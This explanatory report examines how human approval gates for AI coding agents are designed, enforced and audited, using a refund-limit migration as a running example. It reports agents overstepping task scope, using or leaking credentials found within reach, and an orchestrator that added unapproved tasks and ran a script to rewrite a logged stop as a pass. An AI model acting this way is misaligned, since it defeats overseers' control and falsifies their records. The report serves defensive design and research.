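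*Review at merge* gives the reviewer the whole change and time to think, but it comes too late to stop anything the agent did during the session, such as running the migration on the live database. How long a change waits depends on the reviewers' queue, which grows as agents write more. Automated reviewers can take over part of the work. According to tianpan.co, Cloudflare assigns two automated reviewers to a trivial change, four to a mid-size one and at least seven to a large or security-sensitive one. It also reports that Cloudflare's system ran 131,000 reviews in a month, with a median time of under four minutes. These figures are second-hand and don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

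*Approval at deployment* is the only option that lets one person see the code, the live data and the production settings together. But the approver may face dozens of changes in one release while everyone waits for finished work to go out. A refusal delays every change in the release, including those that nobody needed to check.

The refund change needs several of these arrangements because its two most likely mistakes appear at opposite ends of the process. The unwanted hold would appear in the plan and the wrong number in the production settings.

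### How Anthropic moved its own boundary

During 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of changes that wait for a person. In March, it launched Code Review, a set of agents that comment on pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the product would not approve them, because "that's still a human call". Willison's (2026) *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* reports that by July, Claude Tag, an agent that works through Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. AI Engineer's (2026) summary of the same conference session says that critical areas, including the system prompt, still needed approval from a code owner, the person designated for that code. On other changes, a bot often did most of the review.

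In August, Clinton wrote that Anthropic reserved human review for "regulated or truly critical code". The company kept strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, it logged every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people checked a sample weighted towards risky changes.

Part of the reason was the volume of merges at Anthropic, which rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Those figures come from @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese summary of *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company's 13 October post about the system it had built to store its code. The system's builders still reviewed every change request to it, but Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes them as saying they examined a change's intent instead of reading every line. The company also concentrated on automated testing between merge and deployment.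 A faulty merge does less harm when tests can still catch it before release, which weakens the case for making each merge wait for a person.

Two days later, a second post set out the Claude Code team's rules. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* summarises them. A classifier assigns each change to a tier:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
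| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can require a person even when the tier doesn't, and any unresolved finding from the automated reviews blocks the merge. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. It tracks how long changes wait for people, as well as the rates of reverted changes and incidents. The team reasons that if those rates rise, it has only moved the human work elsewhere.

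In November, Anthropic began selling a similar arrangement under the name Claude Ship. A customer writes an approval policy in a file in the repository, and an agent approves the changes that the policy allows. With automatic merging on, a change can reach the main branch without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Editing the policy file changes which steps need a person, so those edits need a human checkpoint too.

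Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run the approval agent in observe-only mode. A team can then compare the agent's verdicts with its own reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers approve nearly everything, close agreement with them is weak evidence that the agent reviews well. Clinton describes a harder test, in which Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers.

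The company reports that the Claude Code team's merges more than doubled from June to September, while the share of changes it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. The share could also have fallen because agents submitted more trivial changes, which rarely need reverting. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figures. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* notes that the product carries a warning that it "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The results are consistent with the new rules being safe, but other things changed at the same time.

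### The case for fewer checkpoints and the case against

People have limited attention, so a checkpoint on every change leaves little for each one. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on how to monitor agents that misbehave covertly. When people reviewed only the cases a monitor had flagged, the detection rate was about 15% higher than when they oversaw everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment did not involve software review, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Clinton points to Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%.

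Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most new code, and that incidents rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Even if each change is as safe as before, more changes mean more failures for customers.

The strongest objection is that an agent can remove a safeguard through small steps that each pass without a person's review. Suppose an agent adds a switched-off option that exempts test accounts from the refund limit. A later change renames "test accounts" to "trusted accounts". A third adds some real customers to the list and switches the option on. Under tiers like Anthropic's, the first could pass as an addition behind a switch and the second as a change of wording. A policy that allows small configuration edits without review would pass the third. Support staff can then again refund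 any amount to those customers, without any person having decided to allow it. The agent needn't intend this, since each change could answer a reasonable request.

The objection counts against thresholds applied to one step at a time. It doesn't support asking a person to approve every step, because a reviewer who saw the three changes on different days could approve them all. A better defence is to compare the system at release with the last version a person authorised, and give the payments lead a list of everyone who can now receive a large refund without a supervisor. Sampling automated approvals gives a second chance to notice the pattern.

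People who rarely review may also lose the knowledge that reviewing requires. Jarmak takes this concern from Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial control rooms, and nobody has measured this loss for coding agents. Some teams avoid the problem by reviewing everything. On MacIver's team, the person who opens a pull request reads all the code Claude wrote, then a second person reads it too, and the team still catches bad mistakes. Teams cut checkpoints because they have too few reviewers, so a team whose reviewers can keep up has much less to gain from cutting them.

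### When nobody answers

An approval request that nobody answers should count as refused. *Tool Approval*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a testing framework that rejects any tool call no approver handles once approval mode is on. The sample configuration in Waxell's *Approval Policy* blocks a deployment if nobody responds within 60 minutes, and Preloop's example allows 30 minutes for review. These time limits are illustrations, and neither vendor offers evidence for them. Waiting is pointless where nobody can answer, as in an automated test pipeline. The tool described in *approval flow* has a setting that denies such requests immediately.

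Blocking is a safe default only if the system can safely stay in the state where it stopped. A migration that pauses halfway for approval could leave some refunds on hold and others not for a whole weekend, so the agent should request approval before the migration starts. The team also has to decide how much work to pause. Jarmak warns that if the agent keeps working, a refusal may arrive after later steps have taken effect, while stopping every agent lets one doubtful case block unrelated work. In the refund example, the agent could keep writing documentation but not start anything that assumes the migration has run.

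If the payments lead is on holiday, the request should go to a deputy with the same authority over refunds, not to whichever engineer is online, who can't judge the policy. A short deadline can also do harm. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), whom Jarmak cites, found that time pressure made pathologists' errors from trusting an AI more severe, though no more frequent. It is therefore better to use a deadline to bring in the deputy than to hurry the lead.

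Emergencies are the main exception to advance approval, because waiting can do more harm than the action. Jarmak recommends recording, for any bypass, who was responsible, why they used it, how far it went, what they knew when they decided and what has to happen afterwards. Without that record, people will start using the bypass whenever they are under pressure.

A second person can review an action afterwards if waiting would cause greater harm, the team can undo the action, and someone with emergency authority decides at the time. Turning off a new feature or restoring the previous version usually qualifies. Anthropic's Claude Code team makes this easier by putting new behaviour behind switches that it can turn off without a deployment. Writing and deploying a new fix is riskier because it puts untested code into a system that is already failing. Clinton's incident-response agent can diagnose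 a fault and sometimes write the repair, but it can't deploy the repair.

Suppose someone enters 200 after all, and on Friday evening every refund above £2 starts going to a supervisor. The on-call engineer can switch the limit off at once and record why, which returns new refunds to Thursday's rules. But the refunds already on hold should wait for the payments lead or the deputy, because releasing them would pay out money that the company may not get back.

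## What makes an agent wait, and stop when refused?

The refund migration waits for the payments lead only if software holds it back. The model requests to run the script, and the harness determines what happens next. The harness must then run what the lead approves and block what she refuses. It can fail at either, and an agent that can change or bypass the harness's controls can defeat both.

### From request to result

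Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, describes one way to make an agent wait for approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent's code calls that tool, the runtime (the part of the harness that executes the code) records the call with its arguments and stops before the tool runs. A person sees the pending call and approves or rejects it. If the person approves, the runtime starts the same code again, replays the finished calls from a stored log, runs the approved call and continues. The pending request is stored on disk, so the agent doesn't have to keep running while it waits for a decision.

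Each step can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the migration | The harness recognises a call that needs approval | The agent changes the database by a route that the rule doesn't cover |
| The harness saves its state and asks | The lead sees the exact call, and the request survives a restart | A restart wipes the request |
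| The decision returns | The harness matches the answer to the right request | With two requests open, the harness acts on only one answer, or it treats silence as a yes |
| The harness resumes after a yes | The migration runs once | It never runs, runs twice, or runs after the lead has changed her mind |
| The harness cancels after a no | The migration never runs, and the model receives the refusal | The workflow moves to its next step whatever the answer was |

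It is easy to mishandle an approval request that nobody answers. One of Cloudflare's examples checks whether an approval arrived in time and raises an error if it didn't. Its basic example, which waits up to seven days for approval of an expense claim, processes the claim without that check. If the wait returns nothing when the time runs out, as the other example assumes, a developer who copied the basic version would pay every claim that nobody had looked at.

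The harness should also record what happened at each step. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for controlling the packaged instructions that agents load, has the runtime record the request, decision and outcome of an irreversible call. For some packages, a program approves the call on the operator's behalf and the runtime writes the same three records, so a complete set shows that the request was answered but not whether a person answered it.

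### Three kinds of enforcement

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts the controls on coding agents into three kinds, according to what the agent is able to ignore.

*Persuasion* means instructing the model, for example "Never run the migration on the live database without asking". The model usually follows such instructions, but it can decide not to. *Front-loaded structure* means agreeing on a careful specification and plan, then trusting the agent to build what they describe. The plan may have passed through a real gate, but nothing afterwards forces the agent to follow it. With *controls the agent cannot edit*, a program, not a model, decides which step comes next, the tests are locked while the agent works, and the work can't advance until a person answers.

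Many current tools have controls that could serve as the third kind. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists several, including hooks in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, that can block a tool or stop the agent from marking a task complete. GitLab's controls allow, deny or ask about each tool an agent wants to use. Whether such a control belongs to the third kind depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can edit the file that defines a hook, the hook works only as long as the agent leaves the file alone.

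Hartman, who works at the data company Databricks, built Consort, a framework of the third kind. Hartman compares it with four rival frameworks by analyzing their features, and hypothesizes that stricter enforcement produces better code, but this has not yet been tested. The three categories are useful even if that hypothesis is wrong, because they help readers consider what would happen if the agent didn't cooperate.

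### How well do instructions hold?

Instructions can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks that left room to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code attempted 76 such scenarios with two versions of the prompt, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised.

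| Model in Claude Code | Runs outside the request, with the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A team should write down the scope of a task clearly, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within it. No failures in 76 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, and two of the three models still overstepped when the boundary was stated. Qu and colleagues also chose these scenarios by hand. In a larger set, where the wording, files and other features varied at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. They also warn that an agent may be matching its actions to the wording of the statement, which doesn't show that it could work out the boundary itself. That ability matters when nobody has written the boundary down, as with the refunds that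 customers had already requested.

The harness made a larger difference. Across the 500 scenarios in the larger set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The two harnesses differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare instructions directly with a gate. The instructions were a one-page rules file in the repository. The gate, a filter with no model in it, sat between the agent and a mock service and blocked forbidden requests. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts and gave three agents tasks with a tempting forbidden route, such as an old endpoint marked "do not use". In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules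 file and twice with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests made in these attempts.

We can't tell from three attempts against two whether the file helps. A mistake in Dhuri's script also put every run with the rules file, and every run with no file, behind the gate, so the study can't show what the file does alone. The only ungated runs at these boundaries used a neutral file of the same length, and a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. The gate result is more useful because the gate's blocking didn't depend on what the agent had read.

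An agent can go wrong even when it obeys its instructions. One of Dhuri's rules required agents to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Codex followed the first rule, and its code passed only 67.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without a rules file. The other agents followed the task, and their scores barely changed.

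### An agent that ran its own checks

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, show what can happen when an agent also has to enforce the instructions. They studied the records of nine features in seven projects, ranging from a Fortran solver to books. They had done the work themselves with Claude Code in September and October 2026. In their workflow, the user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, one after another. The main agent, the *orchestrator*, then gives each task to a separate *executor* agent with a list of the files it may change.

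After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory it took at the start of the round. If a file has changed that no task declared, the rules require the orchestrator to stop. Almost all of the system's rules rely on persuading the agent to follow them. The only named exception is the reviewing agent's restriction to read-only tools, which Claude Code itself enforces.

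The orchestrator recorded 247 of these block checks. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped work because of them in four. Most of the flagged changes were innocent:

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks |
|---|---|
| A cloud-sync program altering files in the folder | 6 |
| The orchestrator, acting on what the logs describe as the authors' request or authorisation | 3 |
| A verification command that rebuilt some files | 1 |
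| An executor that ran an unrequested syntax check | 1 |

The sync program caused three of the four stops, and the executor caused the fourth. The executors mostly kept to their declared files, although one deleted temporary folders without asking and rewrote code that nobody had asked it to change.

The orchestrator was less reliable. While revising a technical book, it asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes. After the figures changed, the authors objected and ordered a reversal. The next block check flagged the reversal as undeclared, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to rewrite that stop as a pass. The script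 edited the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log. Four minutes after that, the orchestrator checked the next block without having heard from the authors.

The other 236 checks are weak evidence that nothing undeclared happened, because the orchestrator did some of the work, compared the files, judged the result and wrote the entry. Separation of duties guards against the same problem among people. When Abdo and Brom read every entry, they found undeclared changes in some that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, including moves and deletions it had made itself. On at least three occasions it also took a new inventory after changes outside the tasks, so later comparisons could not detect them. Nobody can rerun the 247 comparisons, because the orchestrator saved inventories only for whole rounds. An entry that counts against the orchestrator, such as the logged stop, is easier to believe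 than a clean one.

The study has a similar weakness, because Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written. They also had no comparison group that worked without the checks, so the study can't show how many bad changes the workflow prevented. As a remedy, they propose letting ordinary software run the check, but they haven't tested this. The software would compare the contents of files, save an inventory after every block and impose a stop that the model can neither ignore nor rewrite.

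A study in a different setting offers some support for this. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues had agents work on scientific code in repeated cycles. According to Abdo and Brom's summary, loops exceeded their limits when those limits appeared only in the prompt, and one ran for 67 cycles when its limit was 30. Dhruv and Knobbe's team also built a loop in which a program enforces the limits between cycles, so the agent can't exceed them.

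### Keeping the credential out of reach

Even a stop enforced by code fails if the agent can go around it. A checkpoint on the migration tool does nothing if the live database's password is in a file on the agent's machine.

*Credential confinement* closes that route. A separate component holds the password, checks that the action has been authorised and makes the connection itself. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, the agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name. The gateway fills in the real value only after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no password to use. *aiAuthZ* ranks this as stronger protection than scanning configuration files for tools that would bypass the gateway, or putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

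Confinement can also improve the audit trail. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker that keeps the secrets, grants limited uses of them and exports evidence of each use. Because the broker makes the connection itself, this evidence doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

A prompt can't provide this protection, because an agent told not to use the production password can still reach it. Jarmak makes the same point about an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and its backups, noting that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities. Agents do pick up credentials within reach. In one scenario from *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark to *Overeager Coding Agents* by some of the same researchers, the user asks only for an old database to be moved to a new schema. All four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials during the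 move.

Dhuri saw something similar. In all five runs without the rules file, the agent OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the rules file, that token never reached the service, though in one run OpenCode tried an administrator's token from a backup file and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to show that the rules file made the difference. Dhuri had also accidentally left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all of them while listing its settings. Many agents probably get credentials they don't need through similar accidents.

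Confinement works only if there is no second copy of the password in a backup, a log or a deployment script that the agent can edit. The permission should also be narrow and short-lived. *Lingering Authority* (2026) argues that access granted for one part of a task should end when that part does, because an agent may otherwise use it later for something else. For the refund limit, the deployment system could hold the database password and run one named migration after the lead approves it. The agent would write the migration but never receive an open connection to the live database.

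### Stopping refused work and finishing approved work

Even with the controls outside the agent's reach, the software that carries the decision can lose it or ignore it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) define two requirements in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. *Refusal safety* means that no refused action takes effect after the decision, even if the action is later undone. *Authorisation completeness* means that every approved action finishes within a set limit, as long as the action is still possible, the approval still stands and any conditions on it still hold.

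Testing only refusal safety or only completeness is misleading, because a program that never acts scores perfectly on the first, and a program that always acts, whatever the answer, scores perfectly on the second. The researchers therefore ran each test case twice from the same starting state, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They checked the resulting records, such as whether an order was cancelled, instead of trusting the agent's final message. They supplied the decisions themselves, so the study tests software and not human judgement.

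They applied this idea to the model, the harness and the finished workflow. The harness result below is for CrewAI, a framework for building agents, and the finished workflows were public workflows for n8n, an automation tool.

| What they tested | Refused actions that took effect | Approved actions that did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 pairs each | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| CrewAI, resuming paused work | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
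| Public n8n workflows | 4 of 59 | None, because the researchers excluded workflows that failed this part |

The models were good at stopping. In most of the seven cases where they didn't finish approved work, they asked again or lost track of part of it. In one case, the model cancelled the first of two orders, then asked for approval for the second even though it already had it. In another, it found a price difference and reasonably asked the customer to confirm, so not all seven were mistakes.

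CrewAI's failures came from the framework, not the model's choices. When a workflow had paused where parallel branches joined or where it had to choose a path, the framework recorded the approval but never put the approved step back in its schedule. After the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions finished. The 50% loss isn't a failure rate for CrewAI in ordinary use, because the tests repeated 42 proposals under conditions chosen to expose such faults. It does show that a harness needs to reschedule the waiting step as well as save the decision.

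Google's Agent Development Kit lost work in a different way. In each of three tasks, the model proposed two cancellations and the researchers approved both. When the two approvals arrived together, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with every model, but it carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

In banking tasks, the Agno framework acted on approvals that were no longer valid. Some approvals allowed a transfer only if the account kept a minimum reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno made the transfer in all four such runs with each model. It also sent transfers that the user had withdrawn before the work resumed.

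All four faulty n8n workflows contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them. Three messaged a customer, queued a video or published a social media post without checking whether approval had been given. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path set the status to "Approved".

The tasks were retail, banking and office workflows, not coding, and Deng and colleagues say that their results don't estimate how common these faults are in use. Coding harnesses also have to save a request, match an answer to it and resume, so they are worth checking for the same faults. Lost approvals can do harm too. If the payments lead approves releasing wrongly held refunds and the harness drops the job, customers keep waiting. An engineer who sees that approved work isn't getting done may also start running it by hand, outside the checkpoint.

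### A paired test for the refund migration

The payments team can run the same kind of test on a copy of last night's data, in which 412 pending refunds are above the limit. The team lets the agent work until it requests the migration, then saves the database, the agent's files and the harness's state, and makes two identical copies of all three. A tester approves the request in one copy and rejects it in the other, using the same screen as the payments lead. The copies need their own database password but otherwise the same deployment system and settings as production, because a gate that exists only in the test environment would not stop the agent in production.

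In the approved copy, the database should have the new supervisor field and exactly 412 refunds on hold, and its log should show one run of the migration. The rejected copy should have neither the new field nor any refunds on hold. The tester should let the agent keep working for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, in case it tries another way to make the change. The tester should also check the database log here, because the final state would look the same if the agent had run the migration and then reversed it.

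| | Rejected copy unchanged | Rejected copy migrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved copy migrated** | The checkpoint worked | The answer made no difference |
| **Approved copy unchanged** | Approved work got lost, or nothing can run | The harness may have swapped the answers |

A simple pair will miss most of the faults that Deng and colleagues found, so the team should repeat it with one complication at a time:

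- Restart the harness between the request and the answer. The approved migration should still run once, and the rejected one should not run.
- Request the migration and the production setting together, then approve the migration and reject the setting in one reply. Only the migration should run.
- Approve the migration and withdraw the approval before the harness resumes. Nothing should run.
- Edit the script after the approval. The harness should notice that it differs from what the lead approved and ask again.
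- Give no answer. Nothing should run when the time limit passes.
- After a rejection, tell the agent that the release is urgent. It should be unable to run the migration by any route, including a direct database command.

One pair may be enough to reveal a scheduling fault like the one in Google's framework, which appeared whenever the same conditions arose. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a single success is weak evidence of how reliably it stops. Even 20 rejections without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. If the team has confined the database password, it has less need for hundreds of runs, because enforcing the refusal no longer depends on the model's behaviour. The team should still repeat the pairs whenever it updates the harness or changes the deployment workflow, since either could change how the software handles the lead's answer without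 changing the screen where the lead gives it.

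## How is an approval tied to the exact change it covers?

If someone changes a migration script after the payments lead approves it, a harness that waited for her approval can still run a version she never saw. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify the version she approved, the rules in force or the steps that led to the action. The entry may also omit the evidence she looked at and any condition she attached.

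*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) uses an invented dispute at an advertising agency to illustrate the problem. A client answers an emailed draft with "looks great let's go", and months later a new marketing chief insists that the company never approved the tagline. The agency has the emails and design comments, but nobody can match the complaint to a particular version, and the person who approved the campaign has left. The paper proposes a signed approval that contains a *hash* of the final work, a short string computed from its contents. Any later change to the work produces a different hash, so the approval no longer matches.

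### Naming the revision

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, computes each commit's hash from the files, the message, the author and date, and the previous commit's hash. Changing one character of the migration, or placing the same files on top of a different earlier commit, produces a new hash. Comparing two hashes shows whether two revisions are the same, but not how much they differ.

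When someone submits a review of a pull request, GitHub stores the account, the verdict, the time and the hash of a commit. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a program that submits a review can supply this hash. If it doesn't, GitHub uses the latest commit in the pull request, called its *head*. Suppose a reviewer reads the refund code for twenty minutes, and the agent pushes a fix in the nineteenth minute. If a tool then submits her approval without a hash, GitHub will record her approval against the fix, which she hasn't seen. The tool should instead send the hash of the version it showed her.

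Someone can also push a new commit between the approval and the merge. GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* records a customer's request for a merge command that includes the expected commit hash and fails if the head no longer matches it. GitHub already had this option, and Bashi AI's merge script uses it.

GitHub can also withdraw an approval if a team turns on the dismissal of stale approvals. It saves the diff at the moment of approval and dismisses the review when the diff changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code to an approved change just before the merge. A looser setting keeps the older approvals and only requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams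 that worry about people adding unapproved content.

### The core gate property

Manji combines these records into one test, the *core gate property*. A merge has the property if someone other than the author approved the merged revision, the required check passed on that same revision, and both happened before the merge.

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved | The engineer approves her own refund code |
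| The approval came before the merge | The reviewer first looks the next morning, when she can no longer keep the code out |
| The approval names the merged revision | The reviewer reads one version and GitHub merges another |
| The check passed on the merged revision | The tests pass, and then a last edit breaks the code |
| The check finished before the merge | GitHub merges while the tests are still running, and they fail |

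Only a reviewer's latest verdict before the merge counts, so an approval that was dismissed or followed by a request for changes doesn't satisfy the test. If the check ran several times, only the latest run that started before the merge counts, so an early pass can't hide a later failure.

The property is stricter than GitHub's rule, which also accepts a required check that was skipped or returned a neutral result. However, it still depends on the check's status being accurate. GitHub lets anyone with write permission set that status unless the team specifies which app must report it, so an agent with that permission might be able to mark the tests as passed without running them.

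"Someone other than the author" means another account, which may not belong to a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number. This setting is off by default, and GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval after new commits, as it does a person's. If an administrator turns it on, a merge can have the core gate property even if no person has read the change.

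### When the revision changes after approval

Several routine operations create new commits, even when nobody has edited the refund code:

| Operation | What happens to the revision | Effect on the core gate property |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the branch | A new head brings in the latest main branch | The approval and the check both name the old head, so the team needs new ones |
| Rebasing | Git recreates the commits on top of the latest main branch, with new hashes | The same, even if every changed line is identical |
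| Squash merging | GitHub combines the commits into one new commit on the main branch | None, because the test looks at the pull request's head |
| Using a merge queue | GitHub tests the change together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it | The property can hold for the head, but the most relevant test ran on a combined revision |
| Merging a stack into itself | Each merge gives the pull request below it a new head | The approvals below become stale |

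A new approval is needed after an update because changes elsewhere in the code can alter what a diff does, even when the diff looks the same. Suppose another team has meanwhile changed the main branch to store refund amounts in pounds instead of pence. A £500 refund is now stored as 500, below the limit of 20,000, so it no longer needs a supervisor. The refund diff has not changed, and the reviewer was right to approve it when she did. Running the tests on the updated branch may reveal the fault, but not if the tests supply their own amounts in pence.

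GitHub doesn't require a new approval after every update. Its documentation lists updating the branch among the events that can make an approval stale. But GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) says that when the last commit shared by the pull request's branch and its target branch changes, approvals usually survive if this introduces no new changes. A merge that relies on a surviving approval of an older head would lack the core gate property even though GitHub allowed it. An auditor would then have to compare the approved and merged revisions to see whether the difference mattered.

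New approvals also take attention. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that re-approving an unchanged diff took "close to zero effort". That makes the rule easy to follow, but it also gets people used to approving without looking. A merge queue reduces the number of re-approval requests because GitHub tests the combined code itself, so the author doesn't have to update the branch first.

Squash merging mainly causes trouble for auditors, because it puts a commit on the main branch whose hash no reviewer approved. If the reviewed branch was up to date with main, the files in that commit are identical to those in the approved head commit, so the auditor can match the two by comparing their contents. Otherwise, Git has combined the change with newer code. Unless the team used a merge queue, the tests may never have run on that combination before the merge.

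Until June 2023, a merge on GitHub could also include unreviewed changes. Someone could create the merge commit on their own machine, add code to it and push it to a protected branch. On branches with the relevant protections, GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents match the merge GitHub would have made. Until June 2023, GitHub also combined approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so code could merge even when no single pull request had the approvals it needed.

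A *stack* is a chain of pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. The refund change could be a stack of three, with the limit at the bottom, the migration in the middle and a screen for supervisors on top. Merging the screen into the migration's branch changes that branch's head, so the migration's approval no longer matches the branch's contents. Branch rules often cover only the main branch, so the next merge, into the limit's branch, can go ahead anyway, as it did when an agent merged a stack at Bashi AI. A team can extend its rules to working branches, or let agents combine the stack freely and require a new approval of the whole before it enters the main branch. The second option is simpler, but a reviewer who has already read the pieces may not read the whole closely.

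### Checking more than the revision

Even an exact match between the approved and merged commits doesn't cover the production setting, which is stored elsewhere, or the rehearsal report the payments lead based her decision on. The guarded-commit design also ties the approval to things like these. In that design, "commit" means letting an irreversible action take effect, not saving a revision in Git.

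At the start, software outside the agent's control fixes the version of the approval policy that will apply. The person who decides sees a defined set of evidence, and the system stores that evidence with the decision in a *ledger*, a record that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A separate program, the *adapter*, holds the credential for the action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

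1. *The path crossed the required checkpoint.* The steps the work went through include the checkpoint that the policy demands for that route. The software that runs the steps supplies this list, never the model.
2. *The policy was fixed.* The decision used the same policy version, and the same earlier ledger entries, as the rest of the process. Nobody can loosen the rules halfway through.
3. *The artefact matches.* The script or file that the adapter is about to use has the hash in the approval record. If the approver edits it, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
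4. *Any reuse or automation was valid.* If an earlier decision or an automatic rule took the place of a new decision by a person, it met the policy's tests for doing so.

Suppose the payments lead approves the migration at 3 pm, after a rehearsal that put 412 refunds on hold. At 3.20 pm, an engineer asks the agent to speed up a slow query. The rewritten script holds refunds of £200 *or more*, instead of only those above £200. When the release reaches the migration, the adapter checks:

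| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Required checkpoint | Met, because the release went through the lead's checkpoint |
| Fixed policy | Met, because nobody changed the rules |
| Matching artefact | Not met, because the edited script has a different hash |
| Valid reuse or automation | Not relevant, because the lead made the decision herself |

A single failure makes the adapter block the release, and the lead then needs to see the new script and preferably a new rehearsal. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would block the release, because the adapter doesn't distinguish trivial edits from important ones. This inconvenience is reasonable for a migration on live customer data.

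The third condition protects only what was hashed. If only the script was hashed, someone could edit a file that the script loads, or change the production setting, and the hash would still match. The payments team should therefore hash the script together with everything it loads, the production setting and the version of the service.

The team can't freeze the live data in this way. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a supplier that goes on a blocklist after someone has approved paying its invoice. The payment is the same, but the approval no longer fits the situation. They therefore tie each approval to the current state of the task and allow it to be used only once. In the refund example, a busy weekend between approval and release could increase the number of held refunds from 412 to 3,000. An approved action can also have effects that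 nobody approved, so a valid approval doesn't prove that the outcome was intended.

The record also needs to show what kind of decision the person made. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires every approval to include the type of decision and the approver's role, along with the version, hash and time. A code reviewer's approval then can't replace a payments lead's, even if both contain the same hash.

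### Evidence for the design

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the guarded commit design separately, but haven't compared guarded commits with a working approval system, such as GitHub's branch rules. To test the first condition, they generated 999 workflow plans. Some were sound, while others had no checkpoint, the wrong kind of checkpoint, or one that covered only some of the routes to the action. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the algorithm recognises the faults its designers had in mind, but it doesn't show that an agent couldn't get around it.

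They also replayed 271,035 records of past decisions about pull requests, translations and writing suggestions, and reproduced the artefact's hash in all 252,386 records that included the artefact. Public records therefore contain much of what the design needs, but none of these included proof of the reviewer's authority.

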